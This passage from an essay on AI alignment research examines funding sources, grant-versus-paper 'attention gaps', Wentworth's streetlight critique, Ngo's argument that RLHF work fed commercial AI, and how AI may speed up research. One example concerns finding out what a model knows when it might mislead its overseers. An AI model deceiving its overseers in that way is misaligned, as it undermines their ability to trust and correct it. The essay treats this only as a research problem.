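Governments have since become major funders. They account for $339 million of the listed grants, or 44%, compared with $415 million from philanthropies. The government total includes about $159 million from the UK's AI Security Institute and its taskforce and $74 million from ARIA, another British government body. The compiler says government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, which can only be true of the yearly amounts. Those amounts are uncertain because some entries are budgets for several years,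 such as Canada's $36.5 million over five years.

More funders probably made it easier to start organisations. The dataset lists 24 organisations founded in 2024 and seven in 2025, many of them with one to five people. Small agendas in the *Shallow review* disappeared more often than larger ones. If the new organisations follow the same pattern, the boom in foundings will be followed by many closures.

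### Whether money led or followed

Money came first in some cases and later in others.

| Direction | Grants | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | None listed before 2024, then $97 million | ARC Evals, a specialist organisation, started in 2022 |
| Interpretability | $1.04 million in total | 657 matching papers in 2025 |
| AI control | $32 million to Redwood Research in 2021–2023 | Redwood had a formal agenda by 2023 |
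| Reward modelling | None listed | 1,777 matching papers in 2025 |

Funders clearly followed researchers into the testing of dangerous capabilities, though $66 million of the $97 million went to Canadian, Australian and European government bodies that the compiler assigned to this direction. In AI control, the money came before the research. Nobody had yet formalised a control agenda, so donors were supporting an organisation, which then chose its direction.

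The most striking figure is for interpretability. The compiler divided the number of papers on each direction by the number one would expect from its grants:

attention gap = papers / (average papers per dollar × grants)

For interpretability the gap is about 37. But the calculation leaves out investment in companies, such as the $50 million that the interpretability start-up Goodfire raised. Adding that sum to the $1.04 million in grants, with the average unchanged, reduces the gap to about 0.75. The compiler had a good reason to separate investment from grants, since investors expect a return. The dataset also leaves out the salaries and computing power that Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for their own interpretability teams. Interpretability therefore wasn't short of money, but got most of it from companies.

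The number of safety papers evidently did not follow philanthropic funding from year to year. Open Philanthropy's technical safety spending fell from $82 million in 2021 to $28 million in 2024 (about $50 million in 2024 by the foundation's own estimate), while the number of papers in the safety corpus grew about sixfold. The corpus more than doubled in 2023, the year after FTX collapsed. Grants from 2021 may still have paid for training and research that appeared later. Donors probably had more influence over work that companies had no reason to fund, such as agent foundations, where the compiler found few papers relative to the funding.

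### Easy problems and selection

Even if donors follow researchers, the field may reward the wrong work. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compared most alignment researchers to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his view, they work on problems where progress is easy and neglect those that might decide whether humanity survives.

Wentworth's main explanation is selection, which doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. In Wentworth's example, Alice spends a few months looking for a way to find out what a model knows when it might mislead its overseers. She correctly concludes that she is making no progress and moves to policy. Bob works on debate, produces small but visible results, and keeps his funding.

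A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. If 100 newcomers split equally between a hard problem and an easy one, and a year later 10% of those on the hard problem and 60% of those on the easy one are still working on it, then 30 of the 35 who remain work on the easy problem, even though nobody has decided that it matters more.

Wentworth adds two other causes. First, a person who notices a hard problem may see no way to start, turn back to something easier and justify the choice afterwards. Second, the field recruits mainly through student clubs of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. Wentworth thinks progress on the hardest questions takes roughly the technical ability of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, which most of those students lack. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with that ability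 and letting them form a mostly separate community.

One reply compared Wentworth to the language researchers who had dismissed neural networks. Neural networks had seemed to avoid the real problem of understanding language, but they solved much of it, which the critics failed to predict despite their expertise. The comparison is a good warning against judging a method by how deep it seems. But language researchers could find out who was right by scoring translations and answers. The problem Alice fails to solve in the example is hard because the feedback itself may be false, and researchers might succeed on easier problems without ever discovering that they had failed on this one.

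Wentworth assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong problems and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. The selection model isn't evidence for this assumption because, as Wentworth acknowledges, easy problems would also come to dominate the field if they were the right ones. The history of sparse autoencoders fits the model only partly. Google DeepMind's team moved away from them despite plenty of visible output, because it wasn't satisfied with what that output had achieved. But it moved to tasks on which results are easier to measure, as Wentworth would have predicted.

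### The pull of the companies

Richard Ngo, who joined Google DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021 and has since left both, puts more of the blame on the companies and on the reasoning of the people who joined them. His argument in *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) starts with the habit of choosing research by its expected effect on the world. He argues that there are so many possible futures that a clever person can nearly always find one in which a prestigious, well-paid project does good.

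Ngo's main example is the *overhang* argument. On this view, holding back progress in one area lets unused computing power or easy discoveries pile up and allow a dangerous jump later, so it is safer to make progress now. But different people applied the argument to algorithms, investment and public awareness, each assuming that some other bottleneck would keep overall progress slow, so their arguments together could justify speeding up nearly everything.

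In Ngo's account, alignment researchers helped to build the products that set off the AI boom. OpenAI staff developed RLHF for language models as a first step towards scalable oversight. Some also joined WebGPT, which let a model browse the internet, partly because looking things up might make the model more honest. WebGPT was a direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Similar projects followed at DeepMind and Anthropic, but the later steps of scalable oversight mostly never came. If this account is right, commercial demand helped bring reward modelling into machine learning, but not the rest of the agenda it came from.

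People dispute how much RLHF mattered. Paul Christiano, who helped develop it, thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo replies that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of a model over 100 times larger trained without it. That comparison may overstate the benefit of RLHF, because the smaller model had probably adapted to the tastes of the people who judged it.

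In the most substantial answer in the comments, Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defends starting with RLHF as good scientific method. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have known whether the improvement came from the arguments or just from human labels. The re-tests of architecture search and sparse autoencoders support this point, since both showed how easily a complicated method gets credit that belongs to a simple one. Marks also thinks alignment research will inevitably make AI more profitable, because many of the obvious faults in AI products are alignment faults.

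Marks would reconsider working in this way if it had made the world less safe, but thinks Ngo has not shown that. Marks argues that things could be worse, since models might have reasoned in a form that nobody could read, or been useless for safety research. Ngo answers that avoiding these outcomes was largely luck, and that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. But if nobody can, Ngo's history can't show that the research did net harm either. Marks explains well why a sincere researcher would begin with RLHF, but is less convincing on why so much of the work went little further.

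Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, described how incentives can work without anyone acting in bad faith. In early 2023 the group saw ways to make language models more capable, such as letting them write out their thoughts. It published nothing about them and continued with theory. Kulveit says "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken", and reports that the group had trouble keeping staff and getting funding until its finances improved in 2026. This is one group's account of itself, but it suggests that withholding research can hurt a group in ways that counts of papers or grants don't measure.

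Another commenter thought newcomers had copied Redwood's work on AI control without understanding why Redwood had chosen it. Newcomers on short grants and training programmes were expected to start experiments almost immediately, when several weeks of reading might have served them better. Redwood has since turned more of its attention to other problems. If this description is accurate, it would produce a fashion cycle in which a leading group moves on while newcomers are still taking up its topic. Similarly, papers on sparse autoencoders kept appearing after DeepMind had made the topic a lower priority.

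### When AI speeds up the research

AI systems now do part of the research in both fields, which could shorten the life of a topic. Ngo writes that Anthropic seems to have been pushing hard to automate alignment research. Ngo expects this to speed up AI development in general, because both kinds of research need much the same skills.

If AI doubled the pace of research, topics would not necessarily turn over twice as fast. Suppose topics have a half-life of three years, and some end because of research results while others end because of grants, hiring or company decisions. If only the first kind of ending becomes twice as frequent, the half-life changes as follows.

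| Endings that depend on results | New half-life |
|---|---|
| None | 3 years |
| Half | 2 years |
| All | 1.5 years |

Machine learning methods should be nearer the bottom of this table, because a method that scores better can quickly replace them. Alignment agendas that end when a sponsor leaves should be nearer the top. New models can still change alignment research quickly by giving researchers something new to study. For example, models that write out their reasoning revived research on overseeing that reasoning within about a year.

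Research done faster with AI may also be narrower. FQxI's *Risky Business*, an article on caution in science, describes a January 2026 *Nature* paper by James Evans and colleagues, who used a language model to identify AI-assisted papers among 41 million. Researchers who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the tools favoured established fields over new ideas. This could distort paper counts. Suppose two topics produce 100 papers each, and half the researchers on the more established one triple their output with AI. The established topic's share of papers rises from 50% to 67%, although nobody has changed topic.

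Chips could add to this narrowing. If methods come and go faster while a new chip still takes two or three years, manufacturers have even more reason to design for operations that every method uses, which would make unusual designs like the capsule network harder to try. But AI might also make such designs easier to try. Hooker mentioned in 2020 that machine learning could help lay out chips more cheaply, and AI systems that write good low-level code could make unusual methods run faster on existing chips.
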